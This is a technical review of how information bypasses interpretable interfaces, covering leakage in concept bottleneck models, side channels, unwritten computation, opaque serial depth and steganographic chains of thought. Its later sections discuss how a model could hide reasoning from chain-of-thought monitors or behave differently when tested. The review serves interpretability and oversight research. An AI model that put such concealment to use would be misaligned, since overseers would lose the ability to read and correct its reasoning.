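# How Models Bypass Enforced Interpretable Interfaces: Concept Layers, Written Reasoning and Tool Calls

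## What an enforced interpretable interface is and how information can bypass it

An enforced interpretable interface is a stage in an AI system that people can read and that designers have built or trained the system to pass its decisions through. Most neural networks compute their outputs using many internal numbers, called activations, which mean little to a human reader. If the computation instead has to go through a short list of named features or through written sentences, a person should be able to see what an output rests on and correct it when it is wrong. This works only if the output depends on what people read at the interface. It fails when there is a side channel, a route by which information affects the output without being readable at the interface.

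An ordinary image classifier predicts a bird's species directly from the pixels of a photograph. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a network that first scores features such as black wings and medium size, then predicts the species from its representation of those features. A birdwatcher who doubts the prediction can check the scores, find that the network scored the wings as brown, change that entry to black and see which species the network then predicts.

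### The concept bottleneck model

Researchers had built classifiers of this sort for faces and animals by 2009, but plain neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design and gave it the form that most later work starts from. An encoder g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept people chose in advance, and a predictor f turns those numbers into the label. The model is ŷ = f(g(x)), so the input affects the predicted label ŷ only through the concept layer ĉ = g(x).

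Each training example needs an input, its true concepts and its true label. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts and 200 species as labels. Their other task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Almost any network can be adapted. The designer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a penalty (a loss) that grows as each neuron's output moves away from its concept's true value. After training, the model needs no more annotations.

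There are three ways to train the two parts, and much of the later evidence turns on which one the researchers chose. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from photographs while the predictor learns, separately, to predict species from the human annotations. The two meet only at test time. Sequential training finishes the encoder first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's own outputs, errors and quirks included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

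L_Y + λ · (L_C1 + … + L_Ck),

where L_Y is the error on the label, each L_C is the error on one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential kind. An independently trained predictor has only ever seen true annotations, so it cannot learn to use anything peculiar to the encoder's scores. A sequentially trained one can. Under joint training the adaptation runs both ways, since the encoder also shifts its scores towards whatever helps the predictor.

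The concepts passed between the two parts may be soft or hard. A soft concept is a continuous score, such as a probability of 0.83 that the wings are black. A hard concept is a yes or no, which *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) obtains by applying a threshold to the score. With hard concepts, the bird model can pass at most 112 bits per photograph to its predictor, while soft concepts let it pass 112 decimal numbers, which can carry far more information. Designers have good reason to use soft concepts, because uncertainty is informative. Lockhart and colleagues construct a case in which one class consists exactly of the examples whose concept is ambiguous, and a hard yes or no discards that information.

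Many newer models represent each concept by a vector of numbers. In Espinosa Zarlenga's general definition, a scoring function reduces each vector to a single probability for people to read, while the predictor receives the vector itself. So what people read may differ from what the predictor uses, even in a model called a bottleneck.

The birdwatcher's correction is an intervention, which means setting a concept to a chosen value by hand and observing how the output changes. When the concept layer holds probabilities, the person enters a 1 or a 0. This is harder when the predictor takes logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before squashing them into the range from 0 to 1, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and to the 5th for "no". They also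 changed related concepts together, since setting a wing to black implies that it is not red. Such interventions show how the predictor uses "black wings", but they are not evidence about what makes a bird a crow.

### Written reasoning and tool calls

Language models also have a readable stage, the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. At first, people prompted models to think aloud. Developers now train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this text gives overseers a rare chance to watch for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

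A model might write out its reasoning for two reasons, propensity and necessity. Propensity means that the model tends to do so. Necessity comes from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Information moves upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens, but never back down. The result of a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

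*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can carry out between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations in sequence at the longest text the model accepts. This is a limit on what the architecture permits, and the model may use far fewer operations in practice, but it leaves a lot of room for reasoning that is never written down. The bound also applies only to sequential steps, and the network can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel within each step.

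The enforcement is thus much weaker than in a concept bottleneck, where the bird predictor has no access to the photograph. A language model writing its answer still has access to the question and to the activations it computed while reading it. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a model that needs to write out its reasoning could in principle use tokens with meanings that no reader could decode. They expect ordinary language by default because models learn from so much human writing.

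A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for an outside program to do something. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model produces a call to a tool named get_weather with "Paris" in the location field. The developer's application reads the call, runs the code and sends the result back to the model, which uses it to write its reply.

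Software can enforce the form of a tool call exactly. The developer writes a schema that lists the fields, their types and sometimes the permitted values, such as "celsius" or "fahrenheit". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how, after each token, the software works out which next tokens would keep the output valid, then sets the probability of all others to zero. A call that fits the schema can still contain a wrong value, and OpenAI also offers tools that accept free text, including arbitrary program code.

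Tool calls are a strong checkpoint on a model's actions when the application offers no other way to act, because every action then has to appear as a call, which someone can stop. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. However, a call need not include any of the reasons for the action.

### Three routes past the interface

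Readable variables can carry information beyond what their labels describe. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so those two concepts are not enough to distinguish them. But the encoder could score fur slightly above tail for cats, and tail slightly above fur for dogs. The predictor could then identify the animal by comparing the two scores, while a person would see only that it has fur and a tail.

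Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's representation carries information that does not belong to the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training objective requires each component to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not limit what else it contains. In the extreme case, a single component could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective. Hard concepts, which can only be yes or no, cannot carry extra information in fine gradations, but the pattern of values across many concepts can still carry more than the concepts mean. The counterpart in a chain of thought is encoded reasoning, which the model writes and uses but a human reader cannot follow.

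Designers often deliberately add a parallel path that carries information around the readable variables. If the list of bird features covers colour and size but omits beak shape, the named concepts are incomplete for the task, and accuracy suffers. One remedy is a residual channel, a set of unlabelled activations that runs beside the concept layer and also feeds the output. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, the predictor changes from f(ĉ) to f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is whatever the extra activations extract from the input. The designer hopes they will supply the beak shape, but they may carry wing colour as well. If they do, a birdwatcher who changes "black wings" to "brown wings" in the concept layer leaves a second copy of the original colour in the residual channel, a drawback that Koh and colleagues noted in 2020.

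A model may also finish its computation before the readable stage begins. Suppose a model receives a yes-or-no question followed by the words "Let's think step by step:". If its activations at the colon already settle the answer, the steps it then writes did not produce that answer. *Hidden computation* is reasoning that a model does in its activations and never writes out. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines this set-up. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model chooses to make a tool call before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to that choice. In such cases, every sentence may be true and free of coded messages, and the reader still learns little about how the model reached its answer.

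Bird classifiers can do this too. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by giving every bird of a species the same features, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. An encoder could match these labels by first recognising a crow and then filling in the features of crows, including ones the photograph doesn't show. Its conclusion could still reach the output only through the concept scores. In a language model, later tokens can draw directly on the activations behind earlier ones, so a conclusion can reach the output without passing through the written reasoning.

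### By-product or concealment

Leaks and bypasses usually happen without anyone or anything intending them. Havasi and colleagues explain the cat-and-dog case as a result of joint training. Slightly changing the fur and tail scores makes the concept predictions very slightly worse but the label predictions much better. This lowers the total loss, so training favors the change. A small λ strengthens the effect.

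Surplus information can get through even without that incentive. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, consider encoders trained before any labels are used. A soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. Two photographs that both lack black wings will generally lie at different distances from that boundary, and the difference gives information about the photographs. A predictor trained afterwards can use this information, even though the encoder was not trained to supply it.

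Deliberate concealment would require much more. The system would need to have some aim of its own, have information that somebody is reading the interface, and shape its readable output to mislead that reader. Korbak and colleagues (2025) treated whether models can obfuscate their reasoning on purpose as an open research question, and saw such obfuscation as a danger mainly from more advanced models. Most of the evidence on enforced interfaces concerns by-products of training. It can show that a route around the interface exists and how much information passes along it, but a route that training opened by accident is poor evidence that the model has a motive for using it. Finding no leakage does not rule out deliberate concealment either, because a test that catches accidental leakage may miss a system that behaves differently when tested.

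### Probes, ablation and mutual information

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses a simple probe, which takes the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers, then measures how closely a new case's activations align with that difference. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a limitation that Koh and colleagues stressed when they compared probes with interventions.

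Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes or neutralises the component and measures how much worse the output gets. Havasi and colleagues, for example, replace the contents of a residual channel with values predicted from the named concepts alone. This indicates how much the model relies on information in the channel that the concepts don't predict.

Mutual information measures, usually in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, which is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that uncorrelated concept representations can still share a lot of mutual information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a published measure of leakage to several designs. The measure compares how much information a predicted concept carries about the label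 with how much the concept's true value carries. If a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, all of them furry, the true value of "fur" carries zero bits about which animal is in the picture. A predicted fur score that is always higher for cats than for dogs carries one bit, which is enough to tell them apart every time.

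## Theory: how much information an interface can block

Mutual information gives leakage an exact definition. Let Ci be the true value of concept i, Ĉi the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage from inter-concept leakage. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉi; Y) > I(Ci; Y),

which means, for example, that the model's "black wings" carries more information about the species than real black wings do. Inter-concept leakage occurs when, for two different concepts i and j,

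I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj).

In this case the model's "black wings" carries more information about some other feature, such as size, than real black wings do.

Both definitions compare the information in the representation with the information in the true concept, rather than with zero, because true concepts are informative too. Suppose small and large birds are equally likely to have black wings, so true wing colour carries no information about size. An encoder that scores black wings at 0.90 on small birds and 0.95 on large ones classifies every black wing correctly but still leaks the bird's size.

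Espinosa Zarlenga notes that researchers can usually only estimate these quantities, because most representations are continuous and many have a large number of dimensions. The definitions also cover only one concept at a time, so they can miss information that lies in a combination of scores. In Havasi and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, the predictor compares the fur score with the tail score. Suppose the lighting in a photograph moves both scores up or down together, by much more than the small gap between them. Either score alone then carries almost no information about the animal, but the difference between them always identifies it. Comparing I(Ĉ; Y) for the whole layer with I(C; Y) for the whole set of true concepts would reveal this leak, but the extra dimensions make estimation harder.

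### Why incomplete concepts reward a bypass

The concepts are incomplete for a task when

I(Y; X | C) > 0,

where X is the input. Someone who already knew every true concept would still learn something about the label by looking at the photograph. If the photograph determines the concepts, its information about the label splits into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(C; Y) + I(X; Y | C).

A predictor that receives only the true concepts has at most I(C; Y) bits of information about the label. If the concepts are fur and a tail, and the data has equal numbers of cats and dogs that all have both, then I(C; Y) is zero and I(X; Y | C) is one bit, so the predictor can't do better than a coin toss. The label loss can fall below chance level only if the missing bit reaches the predictor, and it falls by the same amount whether the bit arrives through distorted concept scores or a residual channel. The concept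 loss penalizes distorted scores but doesn't limit what a residual channel carries.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a later task will need. Automated pipelines that propose concepts have not solved this, since classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 unlabelled activations beside the concepts reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a model whose predictor learned only from true annotations. Incompleteness may not explain the whole gap, because the second model also makes errors predicting the 22 concepts.

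### What a strict bottleneck guarantees

The data processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory: processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot add any. If the prediction Ŷ depends on the photograph only through the concept layer, then

I(X; Ŷ) ≤ I(X; Ĉ) and I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Ĉ).

Whatever the training method, any information the prediction contains about the photograph is also in the concept layer, and a person who recorded the layer's exact values would have all of it.

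However, the theorem's bound is in terms of the learned variables Ĉ, not the true concepts C. The learned score for "black wings" can carry more information about the species than the presence of black wings does, because the concept loss does not limit how much information the score contains.

The guarantee also requires the bottleneck to be the only route from the photograph to the prediction. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes models with a residual channel Z. For these models, the inequality bounds the prediction by I(X; Ĉ, Z), which does not limit how much information bypasses the concepts. Debot and Marra restore the bottleneck by replacing Z with values that do not depend on the photograph, for instance values sampled from those produced across the training set. The photograph then affects the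 prediction only through the concepts, so p(y | c, x) = p(y | c).

### Counting the bits

The number of values a concept can take limits how much information it can carry. A hard concept has two values and carries at most 1 bit. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits. Eight hard concepts have 256 combinations, which is enough to identify the species, and two rounded scores are also enough. Rounded scores for all 112 of Koh and colleagues' concepts could carry up to about 746 bits, nearly a hundred times the amount needed to identify the species.

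Much of this room remains even when the concepts are right. Suppose people read any score above 0.5 as "yes" and any score below it as "no". Each answer then covers fifty rounded values, 0.51 to 1.00 for "yes" and 0.00 to 0.49 for "no". An encoder can therefore get a concept right and still use any of fifty values, which can carry 5.64 bits. Two such scores have 2,500 combinations, enough to encode the species while people still read both concepts correctly. The concept loss discourages this because it is lowest when a correct "yes" is at 1.00, but under joint training a lower label loss can outweigh the higher concept loss.

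Hard concepts remove this slack. A hard concept can leak only by being wrong on some photographs, because one that always matches the truth is identical to the true concept. Real encoders make mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes can carry information. If each of 112 concepts is wrong 5% of the time, the pattern can carry up to 112 × 0.286, or about 32 bits. The predictor receives the values but not which ones are wrong, so it may be able to use only some of these bits, but naming the species takes fewer than 8. Hardening therefore limits leakage but does not rule it out. All these figures are capacities, and only experiments can show how much of that capacity models use after training.

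### Why random concepts can preserve accuracy

A large set of soft concepts can pass on all the information a linear classifier needs, whatever the concepts mean. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) analyses classifiers built on a pretrained network that handles both images and text. The network turns each image and the wording of each concept into embeddings, which are lists of d numbers. A concept's score measures how closely its embedding aligns with the image's, and a linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the scores.

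Their Proposition 4.1 covers concepts that point in random directions, unrelated to the task. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using the image embeddings, then with high probability a linear classifier can also separate them using only the random concept scores, once the number of concepts is on the order of d.

A case with d = 2 shows why. Let an image have the embedding (a, b). Wang and Paschke strung together dictionary words to make meaningless concepts such as "river bright stone". Suppose that phrase has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a second random phrase has (0.8, −0.6). The two scores are

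s₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b and s₂ = 0.8a − 0.6b,

and simple algebra recovers the embedding:

a = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and b = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂.

Anything a linear classifier can compute from a and b, it can also compute from s₁ and s₂ with different weights. The same is true in d dimensions for any d scores whose directions are linearly independent, as random directions almost always are. Recovering the original values exactly requires unrounded scores.

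Wang and Paschke tested 1,000 random phrases as concepts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using embeddings of 512 numbers. Accuracy was 72.82%, compared with 73.03% for a linear classifier on the embeddings. High accuracy from a large set of soft concepts is therefore not evidence that the predictor relies on their meanings. To address this, Wang and Paschke divide the concepts among the branching points of a decision tree. Each of the m branching points then needs on the order of d random concepts of its own, so preserving accuracy takes about m times as many random concepts.

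### A side channel that adds no information

A model may also need a side channel when its concepts are complete. Debot and Marra give an example with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a label that is "yes" when exactly one of them is true (the XOR function). The concepts determine the label, so I(Y; X | C) is zero.

A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. To be right in all four cases it needs

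- b < 0, when neither concept is true;
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, when exactly one is true;
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, when both are true.

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

A side channel with two activations solves the problem. One is on when c₁ is true and c₂ is false, the other is on when c₂ is true and c₁ is false, and the linear predictor only has to add them. A person could work out both activations from the concepts, but the predictor is too simple to compute them, so the channel supplies that step.

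So a model's reliance on a side channel does not prove that its concepts are incomplete. Replacing the linear predictor with a neural network would remove the need for the channel, but would make it harder to follow how the concepts lead to the answer. Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model has representation interpretability if its predictions use only variables people can read, and functional interpretability if people can follow the function that combines them. In the XOR case, the linear model with a side channel has only functional interpretability, and the neural network without one has only representation interpretability.

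### What a language model can compute without writing

Written reasoning also supplies computation more than information. The model writes its chain of thought from a question that it can still read when it answers, so apart from random choices of wording, the text adds no information about the answer that the question did not already contain. Whether the model needs its chain of thought therefore depends on how many steps it can take without the text, which counting bits does not measure.

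Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. Their gates may read any number of inputs at once, and some can test whether most of their inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. The class NC¹ lets depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads at most two inputs. In both classes, size may grow only polynomially with input length, which rules out lookup tables that list every possible input.

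*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that places one pass through a transformer within TC⁰. The result assumes a fixed number of layers, a text length that grows at most polynomially with the input, and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows conversely that fixed-depth transformers without intermediate steps can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their width may also grow polynomially.

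TC⁰ includes many computations. For example, suppose a list of instructions turns a 60-position dial by various amounts. The dial's final position depends only on the total, and a shallow circuit can add up all the turns at once.

Five cups in a row can be put into 60 arrangements by shuffles that each make an even number of swaps. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles A₅. The final arrangement after a list of these shuffles depends on their order, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. A person would write down the arrangement after each shuffle. A circuit can finish in fewer steps by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so that 128 shuffles take seven rounds. The problem is therefore in NC¹, and it is as hard as any problem in that class. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) concludes that no fixed-depth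 transformer of polynomial width can track such sequences at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) derives a similar limit for questions made up of nested sub-questions.

These results assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) still listed as a conjecture, though a standard one.

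He and colleagues apply the argument to models that developers have already trained. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. They prove in their necessity theorem that if a model's written chain of thought is replaced by something unrelated to its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, whatever its training. For long lists of cup shuffles, the ceiling is close to 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. This again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem. Filler tokens do not help because their content is fixed in advance, so they let the model do more work in parallel but do not lengthen the sequence of steps.

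These theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, but real inputs are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can handle problems of this type up to a length that grows exponentially with its depth. Training may not find such efficient solutions. He and colleagues trained small transformers to track the shuffles without a chain, and models with two layers tracked about 8 shuffles, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Large language models have many more layers, so the theorems do not rule out fairly long computations that the models never write down.

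### Putting a number on unwritten steps

Opaque serial depth quantifies the argument for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it by counting operations that take at most two inputs each. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add many pairs at once.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one for a multiplication and one for an activation function. The second takes 4, because it also has to sum four numbers, which adds 2 steps. The output takes 3, for a multiplication and a sum of four numbers. The total depth is at most 9. It could be lower, because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is generally intractable.

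Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers under slightly different counting rules:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the activations, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Sheffield and colleagues find no openly available model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

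Architectural changes matter far more than scale. Some experimental models take their own activations as input where an ordinary model would take a written token. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth in the example by a thousand, to almost five million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that keeping activations in memory between queries removes any bound based on the model's size and text length, because each stored item may result from any amount of earlier unread computation.

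All these figures depend on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if the intermediate stages count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

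Sheffield and colleagues judge whether a point is readable by where its text comes from. It counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if the model can output only symbols from that initial training, and if developers have not since turned those symbols into a code for some other kind of data. Developers can check these conditions before they train a model, but the measure does not account for what ordinary later training does to the text, so the calculated depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually garbles the chain of thought.

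### Why necessary text need not be legible

Even text that a model needs may be unreadable, as Korbak et al. pointed out, because a limit on unwritten computation does not determine how the text represents intermediate results. For example, a model could solve the cup problem by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, but consistently use 60 unrelated words in place of the names of the 60 arrangements. The model would need this text just as much, and the necessity theorem would still apply, but a reader without the key would learn nothing from it. He et al. state that their theorems do not require the chain to be faithful or readable.

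The text can also look normal while carrying hidden information. One model design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token could carry up to 17.2 bits. Grammar and meaning greatly limit the choice of tokens, but wherever two wordings are equally natural, the choice between them can carry one bit. Eight such choices are enough to identify one of the 200 bird species. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers can support undetectable steganographic reasoning, and they expect that training a model specifically to do this would eventually work.

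Like Korbak and colleagues, they expect models to write readable text by default because models learn to write from human text. They add the condition that later training gives models only weak incentives to write differently. This expectation is reasonable, but the depth calculation doesn't support it.

Depth limits also don't force a model to write out decisions that take only a few sequential steps, however much those decisions matter to an overseer. A modest depth doesn't ensure that a model's reasoning is easy to monitor, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate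 predecessors, which may have contributed, but they consider the cause unclear.

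## Controlled tests and scores for leakage inside concept layers

Researchers can test whether trained models use the capacity calculated above by giving a model concepts that are useless for its task. If it still does better than chance, the information it needed must have leaked through the concept scores.

### Tasks that only leakage can solve

The first test of this kind used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model to classify digits as odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but they removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A predictor given only those values could do no better than 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

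Training was sequential, so the encoder never saw the odd-or-even labels. It only had to learn to answer "no" to everything. But it answered with soft scores, which still varied with the image. To see what they varied with, the researchers looked for the direction along which the images differ most from one another. An image's position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position and the "five" score −0.67, so together they gave the predictor a rough estimate of it.

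Joint training causes more leakage. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two coordinates. Their true values determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the best possible accuracy from these values is 75%. The jointly trained model's accuracy exceeded 90%. Its AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network trained on the true values of the two concepts. Each concept score also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score without leakage would give 0.5.

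In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in medical images. They used Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays but allowed the joint model only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared it with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives that concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the oracle's typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.69 and the joint model's was 0.47. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one concept score carried most of the information about the grade that ten did.

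Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential models perform about as well as the oracle and that the problem lies with joint training. However, the sequential model's error averaged 0.64 and was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth. This small advantage is what one would expect if sequential models leak a little, as the digit test found.

### Blobs, and what hard concepts cost

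Lockhart and colleagues used simple artificial data to rule out the objection that, in handwritten digits, the concepts "four" and "five" are related to whether a digit is odd or even. Each example is a point on a plane, and the points form four clusters centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The label is "no", "yes", "no", "yes" from the lowest cluster to the highest. Half the points on each side of the concept's boundary have each label, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label.

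A soft score gives the label predictor nearly all the information it needs, because the score rises with height and the four blobs end up at four different values. With soft scores, a predictor that copied the majority label of the three nearest training examples was right 85.6% of the time. When the researchers cut the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to 49.5%. In a second version, where every point has the same concept value, as in the digit test, accuracy was 98.1% with soft scores and 47.4% with yes-or-no scores.

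Hard concepts therefore stop this kind of leak, but they also discard the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it with Monte Carlo dropout. They ran the encoder many times with different random neurons switched off each time, turned each run's score into a yes or no, and passed on the average. The table gives the share of correct labels for each method.

| Data | Soft scores | Hard concepts | Averaged hard votes |
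|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs, concept uninformative | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| Blobs, concept always "no" | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Blobs, one class fully ambiguous | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |
| Blobs, one class slightly ambiguous | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.595 |
| Odd or even, concept digits removed | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Odd or even, all digits present | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.598 |

Averaged votes did well when one class consisted of points whose concept nobody could determine, and they stayed at chance where chance was the correct result. They recovered little when the ambiguity was slight. Averaging the soft scores over the same runs, without first turning them into votes, brought the leakage back (0.837 on the first set of blobs).

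The last row of the table shows that the effect can be small. This version of the test used threes and fours. A predictor that recognises both and guesses on the other eight digits should be right 60% of the time, and hard concepts achieved almost exactly that. Soft scores added less than five points, whereas the same mechanism produced near-perfect accuracy on blobs.

Hard concepts also reduced accuracy somewhat on real images. Almudévar and colleagues compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with two designs that pass on yes-or-no concepts and model how the concepts depend on one another. When only some of the bird attributes were available as concepts, the ordinary model identified 77.6% of birds correctly, and the other two identified 75.5% and 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary model was 73.8% accurate, and the other two were 68.9%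 and 62.3% accurate. On a collection of animal photographs, however, one of the two designs did slightly better than the ordinary model.

### Random concepts as a baseline

Meaningless concepts had given high accuracy before Wang and Paschke tested random phrases. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues tested random concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each concept by cutting the space of possible images in two at random and recording which side an image fell on. With one such concept, a model could tell odd from even with 59.2% accuracy when the concept was soft and 55.8% when it was hard. With a hundred, accuracy was 92.4% when they were soft and 78.3% when they were hard, compared with 99% for a network that saw the pixels.

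Whether the 78.3% proves that hard concepts leak, as later papers claim, depends on the definition of leakage. Correct answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image carry a lot of information about it, and the true answers are just as informative as the model's. By the mutual-information definition, a score leaks only if it carries more information than the true concept does, so the leakage here is in the 14 points that soft scores added. The 78.3% does show that a list of concepts can be useful for prediction without meaning anything.

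In many recent models, as in those that Wang and Paschke analysed, the concept layer and the predictor are both linear, so together they form one linear classifier on the embedding. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their tests on 100 ImageNet classes, linear models exceeded 85% accuracy whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

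Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already proved a result similar to Wang and Paschke's, with a bound for layers that are too narrow to preserve everything. Suppose the embedding has d numbers, and a layer of k concepts has random weights. The expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d, and zero when k is at least d. Here λ_max measures how much the embeddings vary along their most variable direction. With an embedding of 512 numbers, 51 random concepts lower the bound by only a tenth, 256 halve it, and 512 bring it to zero. A comparison between two concept layers therefore means little if both are wide, but it can separate good concepts from random ones if both are narrow.

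Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a measure called the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight in the final layer for each class. They make the final layer sparse enough to reach a set NEC, such as five, before comparing accuracies. At an NEC of five, their design, which takes its concept labels from an object detector, was 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points more accurate than earlier designs on five benchmarks.

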